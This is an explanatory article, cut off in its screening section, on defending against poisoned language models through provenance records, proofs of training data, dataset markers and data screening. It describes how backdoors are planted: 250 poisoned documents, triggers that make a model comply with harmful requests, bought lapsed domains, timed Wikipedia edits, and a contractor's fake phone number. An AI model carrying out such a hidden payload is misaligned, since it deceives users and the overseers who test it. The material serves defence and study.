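# Data provenance, trigger probing and gold-set monitoring as defences against poisoned language models

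## How training data plants a hidden behaviour, and who can look for it

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. In a large language model, it can cause general damage, such as worse writing or a steady bias towards one brand. It can also create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic, a writing style or a circumstance such as the date. Researchers call the triggered behaviour the payload.

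Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because ordinary test questions do not contain the trigger. Security guidance therefore recommends that developers keep a provenance record, a verifiable account of where each piece of training data came from and what happened to it afterwards. It also recommends probing the finished model for triggers and repeatedly running a gold set, a protected collection of test inputs with trusted answers, to detect changes in the model's behaviour. Whether these defences work depends heavily on the stage of training at which the data was poisoned and on what the person looking for the poison can see.

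### Where the training data come from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a document. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (its billions of numerical parameters) to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The model learns a hidden behaviour in the same way. Suppose a few hundred documents contain an odd string followed by nonsense. Training on each one raises the probability of nonsense after that string, and because the string rarely appears elsewhere, almost nothing in the clean text lowers it again.

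Most pretraining text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish there has some chance of getting text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that chance for comments left on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulation, text extraction kept 72% of the comments they inserted, and the filters behind an open training corpus called Dolma 3 let through 5.5% of the pages that remained. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of pages could carry an inserted comment into the corpus. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate could well be too high, since the team posted nothing on live sites and many sites block automated comments.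 It also rests on one set of filters. Attackers can also buy lapsed web addresses that a published dataset still points to. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of images and captions, in this way at roughly $60.

Suppliers and insiders have more reliable ways to poison the data. A company that sells text, a group that hosts a ready-made corpus, or an employee who assembles the final mixture can alter documents after the filters have run.

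Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically requests paired with good answers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a stranger on the web mostly cannot influence this stage. Someone who supplies the data can, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations usually collect it from crowdworkers or open-source contributors and have trouble vetting it.

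Preference training usually follows. Annotators see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In one common method, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the marked pairs. An annotator is the person best placed to interfere at this stage. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker here cannot write new answers and can only switch which answer is marked as better. Altered comparisons can be enough to install a trigger. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack that made a model write unusually long answers whenever a prompt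 opened with a certain word.

Developers may also adopt a whole preference dataset from outside, and good benchmark scores from a model trained on it are a poor reason to trust it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs improved two models' benchmark results but also raised the attack success rate (the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears), though not very far. After training, both models gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than its alternative in about 99% of pairs, but they produced the payload on their own much less reliably.

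Reinforcement learning removes one way to poison a model when a fixed rule determines the reward, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) observes that such training uses no outside preference labels, so a dishonest annotator has none to flip, at least where the developer trusts the machines doing the training.

### A backdoor as a conditional policy

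The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates backdoor poisoning from availability poisoning, which degrades a model's performance overall. It also lists model poisoning separately. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model itself, so even a flawless record of the training data would not show it.

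The difference between general poisoning and a backdoor is easiest to see in symbols. A language model is a rule that gives, for each input $x$, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible outputs $y$. Write $T$ for the set of inputs that contain the trigger. A model with a backdoor then behaves like this:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{payload}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \in T \\ \pi_{\text{ordinary}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \notin T \end{cases}$$

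The formula describes only the model's behaviour, and the weights contain no such "if" statement. But it shows why testing is difficult. Inputs from outside $T$ give information only about the lower line, however many are tested, and a competent attacker keeps that line very close to what a clean model would do. In practice, the edge of $T$ is often blurred. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* reports that poisoned models often responded to variants of the trigger that had never appeared in training. This complicates a search for one fixed word, but it also gives a tester more inputs that would set off the payload.

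General poisoning has no trigger $T$. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text in which a small share of comments favoured one of two rivals, for instance Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured name in 71.5% of held-out comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Later fine-tuning on clean data shrank the gap to under three percentage points. Anyone who asked the pretrained model a few dozen such questions could have found the bias without knowing a secret phrase.

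The poisoned share of the data is the natural measure for this sort of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, on clean text and found that the relative increase caused by poisoning follows a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. The brand experiments fit this less neatly. At a fixed share of 0.001%, the bias in the pretrained models grew from 3 points in the smallest to 11 in the largest, which had trained on about twenty times as much text and so had seen about twenty times as much poison. Model size also changed, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and poison quantity, but the absolute amount of poison may matter even without a trigger.

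### The 250-document study

There is direct evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more for backdoors than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest pretraining experiment on the question up to that time, run by a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the 13B model saw about 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and trained every configuration three times,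 for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Text was already visibly degraded at a rise of 50. The backdoor never took hold with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it did at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

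"Near-constant" is a fair but inexact description. With 250 documents, the smallest model ended at a rise of about 240 and the others at roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the results for different model sizes were hard to tell apart. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model.

In a second experiment, the team resumed training of Pythia, an open 6.9B model, with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. On eight standard benchmarks, a Pythia model poisoned in a related run scored within 0.01 of the clean one, so capability testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

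The largest model the researchers tested is small by current standards, and they do not know whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in larger ones. They tried a narrow set of behaviours and did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive all the later training that a commercial model goes through. Anthropic's account of the study adds that earlier work had found it harder to plant insecure code or get round safety training than to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Hu and colleagues have since shown that poisoned pretraining data can leave a working backdoor in an agent that runs commands on a computer, so the general concern remains, but the figure of 250 was found for simple payloads.

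### Why the count matters to a defender

If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor however large the training corpus is, a larger corpus gives no protection and offers an attacker more places to put them. If a backdoor instead needed a fixed share of the training data, the attacker would need more documents as the corpus grew. At 0.1%, a rate used in earlier experiments, poisoning the 13B model would take 260 million tokens, or around 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

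Filters also have to catch a larger share of the poison as the attacker writes more of it. In the study, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked, so a developer facing 250 would have to remove 60% of them to get back to the level that failed. The filter would have to catch 96% of 2,500 documents, and 99.6% of 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning that they must catch nearly all the poison. Knowing that 99.99% of the corpus is clean offers little reassurance, because the remaining 0.01% of a corpus of about 150 million documents is about 15,000 documents.

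Anthropic reasonably objects that attackers were always limited more by the difficulty of getting a particular page into the training data than by the number of documents they could write. It adds that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This seems right for an attacker who controls a data source. For one who posts comments in many places and hopes some are included, the number of documents needed still determines how many attempts are enough.

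### A firm with 50,000 support transcripts

A fine-tuning dataset can be small enough for one person to read a useful part of it. For example, a firm that wants a customer service assistant might download an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tune it on 50,000 of its own support transcripts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data. Suppose someone with access to the firm's files, perhaps a contractor who cleaned them, has poisoned 250 of the transcripts, or 0.5%. In each one, the customer mentions the same odd product code, and the reply tells the customer to call a phone number that does not belong to the firm. The finished assistant behaves as the firm hoped when the code is absent.

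Would 250 be enough? Probably, and with room to spare. Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size, and datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Their payload was compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Over that hundredfold range the amount of clean data made little difference. They fitted a curve to the results,

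$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset. On this curve, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 costs the attacker between three and four extra poisoned examples. The authors warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so it would be unwise to lean on the curve outside the range they tested. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial service, with the switch to German as the payload, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. The training settings did matter: a lower learning rate, which means smaller adjustments at each step, pushed the number needed from 20 up to 90 in one series.

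The firm is more likely than a pretraining team to find poisoned data by reading random samples. If an employee reads 500 transcripts picked at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is about 92%, though the employee still has to notice that the phone number is wrong. For 500 documents picked at random from the 13B model's corpus, the chance would be less than 0.1%, assuming all its documents were about as long as the poisoned ones.

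### Three defences, and who is able to use them

A firm in this position usually starts with OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, and this entry is from its list for applications built on language models. The entry makes ten recommendations. Provenance records come from its advice to track the origins and transformations of data, check that the data are legitimate at every stage of development, and keep datasets under version control to detect changes. Government guidance on data security also recommends such records. Trigger probing is a narrower form of the red-team campaigns OWASP recommends, in which testers attack their own system. Gold-set monitoring applies two more of the recommendations, to validate outputs against trusted sources and to set thresholds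 for anomalous outputs.

OWASP gives no figures for how often any of these measures catches a poisoned model. It also warns, in the same entry, that a backdoor may leave the model's behaviour unchanged until the trigger appears and so be "hard to test for and detect". The list is best read as a set of places to look, and not everyone has access to all of them.

| | Model developer | Firm fine-tuning someone else's model | Outside auditor |
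|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Yes, but far too much to read | Usually no; yes for the few models with open data | Only what the developer discloses |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Yes, though suppliers may know more about its origin | Its own data, yes; the earlier data behind the base model, usually no | Only by agreement |
| Weights | Yes | Yes for an open-weight model; no when it fine-tunes through a vendor's service | Yes for an open-weight model; otherwise by agreement |
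| Reference model (a model believed clean, for comparison) | Earlier saved versions, or a new model trained without the suspect data | The base model as downloaded | Often none, or a public model of similar design |
| Outputs | Yes, within its own services | Yes, within its own deployment | Answers to the auditor's own test inputs |

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model at leisure. That argument is fair for a developer who has both, but an auditor who can only send questions to the finished model has to hope that one of them contains the trigger.

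The support firm falls in between. It can check every transcript, inspect the weights and compare the assistant with the base model it downloaded, so it is well placed to catch the 250 poisoned transcripts but poorly placed to find anything that was already in the base model. If a stranger's web pages had planted a backdoor during pretraining, the firm's record of its own transcripts would be complete and accurate but contain no sign of the problem. Comparing the two models could also miss the backdoor, because if it survived fine-tuning intact, it would be present in both.

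## Recording and verifying where training data came from

A provenance record can show which files changed, when, and who changed them, which would make the contractor's 250 poisoned transcripts much easier for the support firm to find. This works only if the firm starts the record before the tampering and prevents the contractor from altering it.

### From the help desk to the model file

Suppose the firm exports its 50,000 transcripts from the help-desk software. Before anyone edits them, it computes a cryptographic hash of each one, which is a short fingerprint that a standard function such as SHA-256 calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same 256-bit value. Changing one digit of a phone number changes the value completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The firm can therefore recompute the hash a year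 later to check whether a file has changed since export.

A list of 50,000 hashes is awkward to sign or publish, so the firm combines them in a Merkle tree. It joins the hashes of transcripts 1 and 2 end to end and hashes the result, does the same for 3 and 4, and so on through the set. It then pairs up the new hashes in the same way until only one is left. If $a$ and $b$ are two neighbouring hashes, the one above them is

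$$h = H(a \circ b)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\circ$ means joining end to end. The last hash, called the root, is only 32 bytes long but depends on every character of every transcript. A tree over 50,000 files has 16 levels above the files. To prove that one transcript belongs to the dataset, the firm needs to show only that transcript and at most 16 other hashes, about 500 bytes. An auditor can check this against the root without seeing any other customer's conversation.

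Anyone can compute a hash, including someone who has just altered a file, so an employee also digitally signs the root. The employee produces the signature with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key approved exactly this root, but not that the person was honest or was the employee.

After that, the data changes for legitimate reasons. The contractor removes names and card numbers, drops duplicates, and turns each conversation into a request paired with an answer. The record of each step needs the root of the input data, the hash of the program used, the root of the output data and the signature of whoever was responsible. The output root of one step is the input root of the next, so the entries form a chain. If each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, nobody can later remove a step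 without breaking the chain from that point on. Each finished version of the dataset gets its own number and root, so that "version 3" refers to one exact set of files.

The last step is to tie the dataset to the model. Just before training, the firm recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. Afterwards, it signs a statement containing the dataset's root, the hash of the base model, the training code and settings, and the hash of the new weights file. This statement is useful, but it would look the same if somebody had trained the model on other data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a tighter link, in which the trainer commits beforehand to a Merkle root over all the examples and to a manifest of sources, preprocessing code and rules about which data may be used. For each training step, the trainer then produces a cryptographic proof that ties the hash of the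 model's state before the step to the hash of its state after it.

A machine-learning bill of materials lists the datasets, base model, software libraries and licences behind a model. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) note in *Atlas* that companies have documented the parts of their products in this way for over three decades, and that regulation has recently pushed software makers to do the same. Other tools record how the parts were put together. SLSA is a set of security levels, with a matching record format, for describing how software was built. In-toto checks that the expected people carried out the expected steps in order, and Sigstore issues signing credentials and keeps a log of signatures that others can inspect.

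### What a swapped transcript changes

Suppose the firm signs version 3 on a Friday, and over the weekend someone replaces transcript 31,407 with a copy that has a different phone number. The next table shows what the firm would see on Monday. The hash values are invented and shortened.

| Item in the record | Signed on Friday | Recomputed on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of transcript 31,407 | 9f3a… | c04e… |
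| Hashes of the other 49,999 transcripts | as recorded | the same |
| The 15 hashes between transcript 31,407 and the root | as recorded | all different |
| Root of version 3 | 5be1… | 70d8… |
| Signature on the root | valid for 5be1… | not valid for 70d8… |

The mismatch at the root is enough to stop the training run. To find the file, the firm starts at the root and follows the differing hash at each level, which takes 16 steps.

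The contractor in the example, however, altered the transcripts before Friday. If the contractor did so while cleaning the data, version 3 already contains the 250 poisoned transcripts, and its root and signature match them. The record still helps somewhat, because it holds the root of the original export. If the firm has kept the originals and the contractor cleaned them with a script, an employee can rerun the script, and its outputs for 250 transcripts will differ from the files in version 3. Hand editing can't be checked this way because nobody can rerun it. If the contractor altered the conversations in the help-desk software before the export, even the first hash in the record is the hash of a poisoned file.

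### Atlas and the official guidance

A record that people keep by hand will have gaps. Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs designed Atlas to write the record automatically as a pipeline runs. A program beside each stage hashes every input and output file, tracks the operations in between, and signs the result. The stage runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the computer that its hardware isolates from other software, and the signing key comes from there too. This is meant for firms that rent their computers. A dishonest employee of the cloud provider would find it hard to change the data during a run and then sign a false account of it.

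Each signed entry contains the hashes of the entries for its inputs, and a log stores the entries in an append-only Merkle tree. When a later stage takes in a file, Atlas checks the signatures and compares the file's hash with a stored known-good hash. It then checks that the earlier stage ran as expected, and follows the chain as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

The team tested Atlas while fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. It added less than 8% overhead to training, though they describe the performance tests as preliminary. They argued that the system is secure based on its design and did not test it with attacks. Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, that participants protect their keys, and that the log's operator is honest and holds accurate known-good hashes. If someone registers a poisoned dataset as the good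 one, Atlas will confirm that later copies match it. Its coverage of graphics processors, on which most large models are trained, was incomplete.

Governments recommend a similar record without naming a product. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance in May 2025. They advise organisations to keep provenance records in a signed, append-only database, so that no single party can change the data without leaving a trace. Whoever makes a revision should sign it, and every lasting change to an item should be added as a new entry. The organisation should check the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database, as the support firm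 would on Monday morning.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that a firm starting from someone else's model ask the developer for assurances about the data and its sources, and for certification that the training data contained no known compromised data. This certification is rather weak because it covers only known compromises, so a developer who never looked for poisoned data could give it in good faith.

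The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them. Souly and colleagues undermined this advice five months later, when they found that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to compromise a model, however much clean text surrounded them.

### Datasets that are only lists of links

The support firm holds its own files, but many public collections of captioned images contain only captions and web addresses, so each user has to download the images again. The content at an address can change in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how far an attacker could exploit this by buying expired web domains. The attack is called split-view poisoning because the user receives different content from what the curator saw.

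At 2023 prices, about $60 or less would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets in the study, including LAION-400M. Older datasets had more lapsed domains, but new ones were exposed too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy the domains behind 0.1% of its images, because domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its curators spent collecting it.

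The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, and returned only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is that training datasets draw on periodic snapshots of the site. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on the page when it is taken. An attacker could usually predict that moment to within about half an hour for a given article. From 18 months of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The rate was higher for 22 of the other languages they examined. They made no edits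 themselves, and they accept that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would make poisoning on that scale unlikely, but an attacker trying to plant a backdoor would need far fewer articles.

A simple fix for lists of links is for the curator to publish a hash of each image along with its address, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. After the team reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the team added a checking option to the most popular download tool. Publishing hashes doesn't help if download tools don't check them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

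Rejecting every image whose hash has changed also discards harmless images. A site might shrink its pictures to load faster or replace them with sharper ones, and any such change gives a new hash. The researchers still had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online, and probably almost all of them would be harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would save many of them. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash, so using one would give up most of the protection.

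Hashes don't protect against a malicious Wikipedia edit that is on the page when the snapshot is taken, because the snapshot's hash will be a correct hash of the malicious text. Giving people time to notice the edit does help. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, about 89.5% would be safe from a randomly timed edit, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Holding a snapshot back for a day to include trusted editors' corrections would raise the share of vandalism they caught from 50% to 90%. Both measures work only if an editor recognises the poison, which may not happen if the edit is subtle.

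Common Crawl and similar archives of the open web are harder still to protect, because nobody has a trusted original to compare a page with, and a page may legitimately change completely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. They advise organisations that can't examine web-crawled datasets properly not to use them until better infrastructure exists. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, because most of their pretraining text comes from the web.

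### Genuine signatures on malicious software

Matching hashes support the claim that nobody has altered a dataset since a certain moment, and a valid signature supports a claim about its source. Content can pass such checks and still be unsafe, as an attack on software packages in the summer of 2026 showed.

npm is a public registry from which developers download JavaScript code. It lets publishers attach a signed provenance statement to a package, which certifies that the package came from a particular code repository through a particular automated workflow. According to *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), by the software company Red Hat, attackers used an infected code-editor extension to take over an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. On May 29, 2026, they used the account to insert malicious code into npm packages that Red Hat maintained.

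Microsoft (2026) identified 32 malicious packages across more than 90 versions. The code, which its makers labelled "Miasma", stole passwords and access keys from the computers of developers who installed it. Microsoft found that the packages "carried authentic provenance signatures" because the attackers had published them through Red Hat's legitimate workflow.

*Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma* (2026), by the security company SafeDep, traces this to the registry's rule for deciding whom to trust. The registry accepted a package if it came from the right repository and from a workflow file with the right name, regardless of which branch (a parallel copy of the code) the workflow ran on. The attackers therefore created short-lived branches, rewrote the workflow there and published from them. The security firm Wiz reports in Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud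 malware wave* (2026) that the malicious changes bypassed code review.

So the provenance statements were accurate, because the packages had come from Red Hat's repositories through the named workflow. Verifying the signatures would have confirmed that origin, but not that the code was safe. A rule that accepted only the reviewed main branch would have blocked this route. The same rule would be sensible for training data, though it would still depend on reviewers noticing what was wrong.

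Microsoft also reports that the malware republished other packages with forged provenance as it spread. This is a separate failure from that of the original 32 packages, where better protection against forgery would not have helped. The damage at Red Hat seems to have been limited. Red Hat found that none of its products had shipped with the malicious versions, and closed the incident on June 17.

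The support firm's contractor is in much the same position as the stolen account in Miasma, which was an attack on software. The contractor has a valid key and permission to change the transcripts, so a poisoned version 3 can have matching hashes, a known source and a genuine signature. The firm still needs data screening to judge the text itself. The record is more useful once the firm suspects a backdoor, because it shows whose changes to examine first.

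### Can a developer prove that nothing is missing?

A provenance record can be accurate and still leave out a dataset. A developer might show an auditor one clean collection of text and not disclose a second that was also used to train the model. To rule this out, the developer has to prove that the training run used only the disclosed data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined the task and called a solution a proof of training data. A prover, usually the developer, claims that training on dataset $D$ produced the weights $W^*$. A verifier tests the claim and should accept it with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ if it is true and reject it with probability at least $1-\delta_2$ if it is false, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both much smaller than one half. Repeating the training run would be a fairly direct test, but it would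 take as much computation as the original run.

Their cheaper approach starts with a transcript of the run that contains the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. The first difficulty is that a dishonest developer could invent a second dataset afterwards to fit the finished weights. To prevent this, the protocol derives the run's random seed from the data:

$$s = H(h_1 \circ \dots \circ h_n \circ r)$$

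Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the hashes of the $n$ training examples and $r$ is a short random number that the developer chooses. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples during training. If the developer later changes a single bit of one example, the seed changes, and the new order does not fit the saved weights.

The verifier checks the order by using a quirk of training. A model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and the advantage then fades. For an example $d$ and saved weights $W$, the memorisation score is

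$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction error and $d'$ ranges over text kept out of training. The score should jump at the first set of weights saved after the model trained on $d$. In experiments with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and with Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters, it did. Testing 1% of the data was enough to expose several kinds of faked transcript, at an extra cost of 1.3% of the training run.

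Memorisation scores work well against a developer who claims data that the model never saw. Poisoning usually involves the reverse, data that the model saw but the developer didn't declare, and the verifier can't compute a score for text it doesn't have. The verifier has to retrain parts of the run and compare the weights instead. Choi and colleagues found that this exposed a 5% addition to one segment of the GPT-2 run, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model contained roughly 0.4 million tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss small additions and so could not yet detect inserted backdoors.

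*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update of the weights instead of occasional saved copies. For each update, the system stores hashes of the data and of the training program's internal state, plus a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It signs these entries and links them in a chain. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data leads from one set of weights to the next. The system was tested on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, it made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

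With undeclared data spread evenly through the run, Liu and Sharma detected almost every attack in the range of sizes that earlier studies had found effective. The even spread matters. If $k$ updates contain undeclared data and the system repeats each update with probability $p$, a simple estimate of the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance is about 92% if the 250 documents are spread across 250 different updates, just under 10% if they are spread across 10, and 1% if they are all in one. The GPT-2 experiments used about 490,000 tokens per update, enough to hold all 250 documents. Such a concentrated dose might not leave a lasting backdoor, but an attacker who knew about the checks would have a reason to try it. Repeating more updates raises the chance but takes more compute.

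The practical version of the system also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the disguised program that signs the entries, which is a substantial assumption because the developer controls the computer. The researchers tested one way round the system by optimising a finished model to try to change its behaviour while keeping its fingerprint the same. The fingerprint check caught every attempt they report.

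Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, would need less trust. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to the dataset and the weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of a calculation on the hidden data. An auditor of the support firm might ask how many transcripts contain a phone number that isn't on the firm's official list, and get a provably correct count without reading any of them. But speed is a serious obstacle. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier proof system that needed just under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters, and the firm's model has 8 billion.

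Choi and colleagues' protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. It needs the training data in advance to compute the seed, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of that data during training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats this limitation and also lists verifying that a given dataset was not used as an open problem. Liu and Sharma's system partly addresses the second problem for developers who run it from the start.

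None of these protocols would stop the contractor, because the 250 poisoned transcripts are part of the dataset the firm declares. An honest proof of training data would include them and still be correct.

### Markers that show whether a model used a dataset

Without the developer's help, the owner of a dataset can sometimes find out whether a model was trained on it. The usual method, membership inference, looks for signs that a particular text was in the model's training data, but it performs little better than guessing on large language models. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proposes a different method, in which the owner plants a harmless backdoor in the dataset before publishing it.

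The owner first chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. The owner then adds marker texts to the dataset that push a model's weights in the same direction as training on the secret pair would, without including the pair itself. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response appear among its 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model not trained on the dataset has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of a hit on each token, so several hits are very strong evidence that the model was trained on it. In a test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, markers made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the probability of getting the result by chance was below $10^{-55}$.

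A positive result is convincing, but a negative one is weak evidence because a developer who filters the data might remove the markers and keep everything else. The markers read like gibberish, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that an ordinary quality filter classed all of them as low quality. The owner also needs to know how the suspect model divides text into tokens, and can't mark a dataset that is already public. The experiments covered only pretraining, so they don't show whether the markers survive later fine-tuning. Even a positive result applies only to the marked dataset and doesn't show what else the developer used.

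The models in the study learned a response that appeared nowhere in their training data, so even with a complete and accurate provenance record, an auditor could search every document for the payload and find nothing. These markers are easy to spot because they look odd, but the authors warn that further work could make them stealthier.

### What an open-weight release leaves out

The base model that the support firm downloaded is a single large file of weights. If the publisher has signed it, the firm can check that its copy is the one the publisher released and was not tampered with in transit. The firm can also record the file's hash. For most open-weight models, it can trace provenance little further back than the published file.

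According to Liu and Sharma, a fully open release includes the training data, the training procedure and the settings, while a typical open-weight release includes only the weights, the model's design and perhaps the test data. A firm using such an open-weight release therefore can't search the training text for a suspicious phrase, check whether the developer verified hashes when downloading web data, or see which filters the text passed through. It couldn't retrain the model without a doubtful source, even if it had the money. It can check the developer's statements about the data only against the model's behaviour.

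A certificate like the one Liu and Sharma propose could fill part of this gap without forcing developers to publish their data. By their account, it would let the user of an open-weight model detect the use of undeclared training data. Checking that a developer left out a particular text would still require the fully open setting. The developer also has to produce the certificate during training, so it can't be added to the open-weight models that firms are already using.

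## Screening training data for poisoned examples

Screening automates part of the work of assessing the text itself, which a provenance record can't do. A program scores every example, and the developer removes or reads those that score beyond a chosen threshold.

The provenance record lets the developer screen some sources more strictly than others. The support firm can compare the transcripts cleaned by the contractor with those cleaned by another employee, and set a stricter threshold for a supplier it has never used. The date of an example can matter too. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* considers an attacker who uses a model partway through its training to create innocuous-looking data. A company worried about this could treat data from that period with more suspicion.

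### Copies, unusual words and unusual gradients

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) lists deduplication as a common filter for pretraining data, along with rules that remove low-quality or toxic text. Deduplication compares pairs of texts and scores their overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The developer chooses a threshold, typically after looking at some borderline pairs, and keeps only one text from each pair that scores above it. Most developers have a reason to deduplicate even if they aren't concerned about poisoning, since *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes it as a cornerstone of preventing models from memorising their training text.

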